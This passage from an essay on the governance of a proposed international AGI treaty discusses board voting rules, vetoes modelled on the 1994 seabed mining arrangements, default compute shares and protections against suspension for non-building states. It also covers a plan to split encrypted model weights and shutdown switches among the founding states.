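A veto of the 1994 kind might still not be enough to bring in both builders. The United States and China would each have one vote in the chamber, the same as two states with far less computing power. If both of those states were American allies, the United States could usually find the three votes needed to block a decision, and China could not. If they were independent, neither builder could count on their votes. A government that owns a large part of the world's computing power may well refuse to depend on two minor owners, and ask for votes weighted by capacity.

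States that cannot build AGI could get more protection from the treaty's starting terms than from extra seats, because a veto preserves whatever is already in place. If the board has to vote before it shares any computing power, three owners can keep the amount at zero. If the treaty instead grants 5 per cent from the first day, and the board can change that figure only by the same voting rule, three owners can block an increase but need 21 more votes to reduce it.

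The Council's procedure for mining applications protects mining companies from the majority by making a recommended plan hard to reject. The AGI board could use a similar rule for decisions to cut off a country. A state's access would continue unless two thirds of the voting members, including a majority in every chamber, voted to end it. If non-building states had their own chamber, this rule would protect poor countries from the owners, because the board could not suspend a non-building state without the agreement of most of the others.

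Even this would bind only governments that respected the treaty. A state with the servers on its territory could still order a company to switch them off, as the American government did in June. Forethought's plan protects the founders from this by dividing the encrypted model weights among them and giving each a switch that can shut down the data centres. Countries in good standing get neither, so an equivalent safeguard for them would be computing power reserved for their use outside the builders' territory, with a copy of the model already installed.
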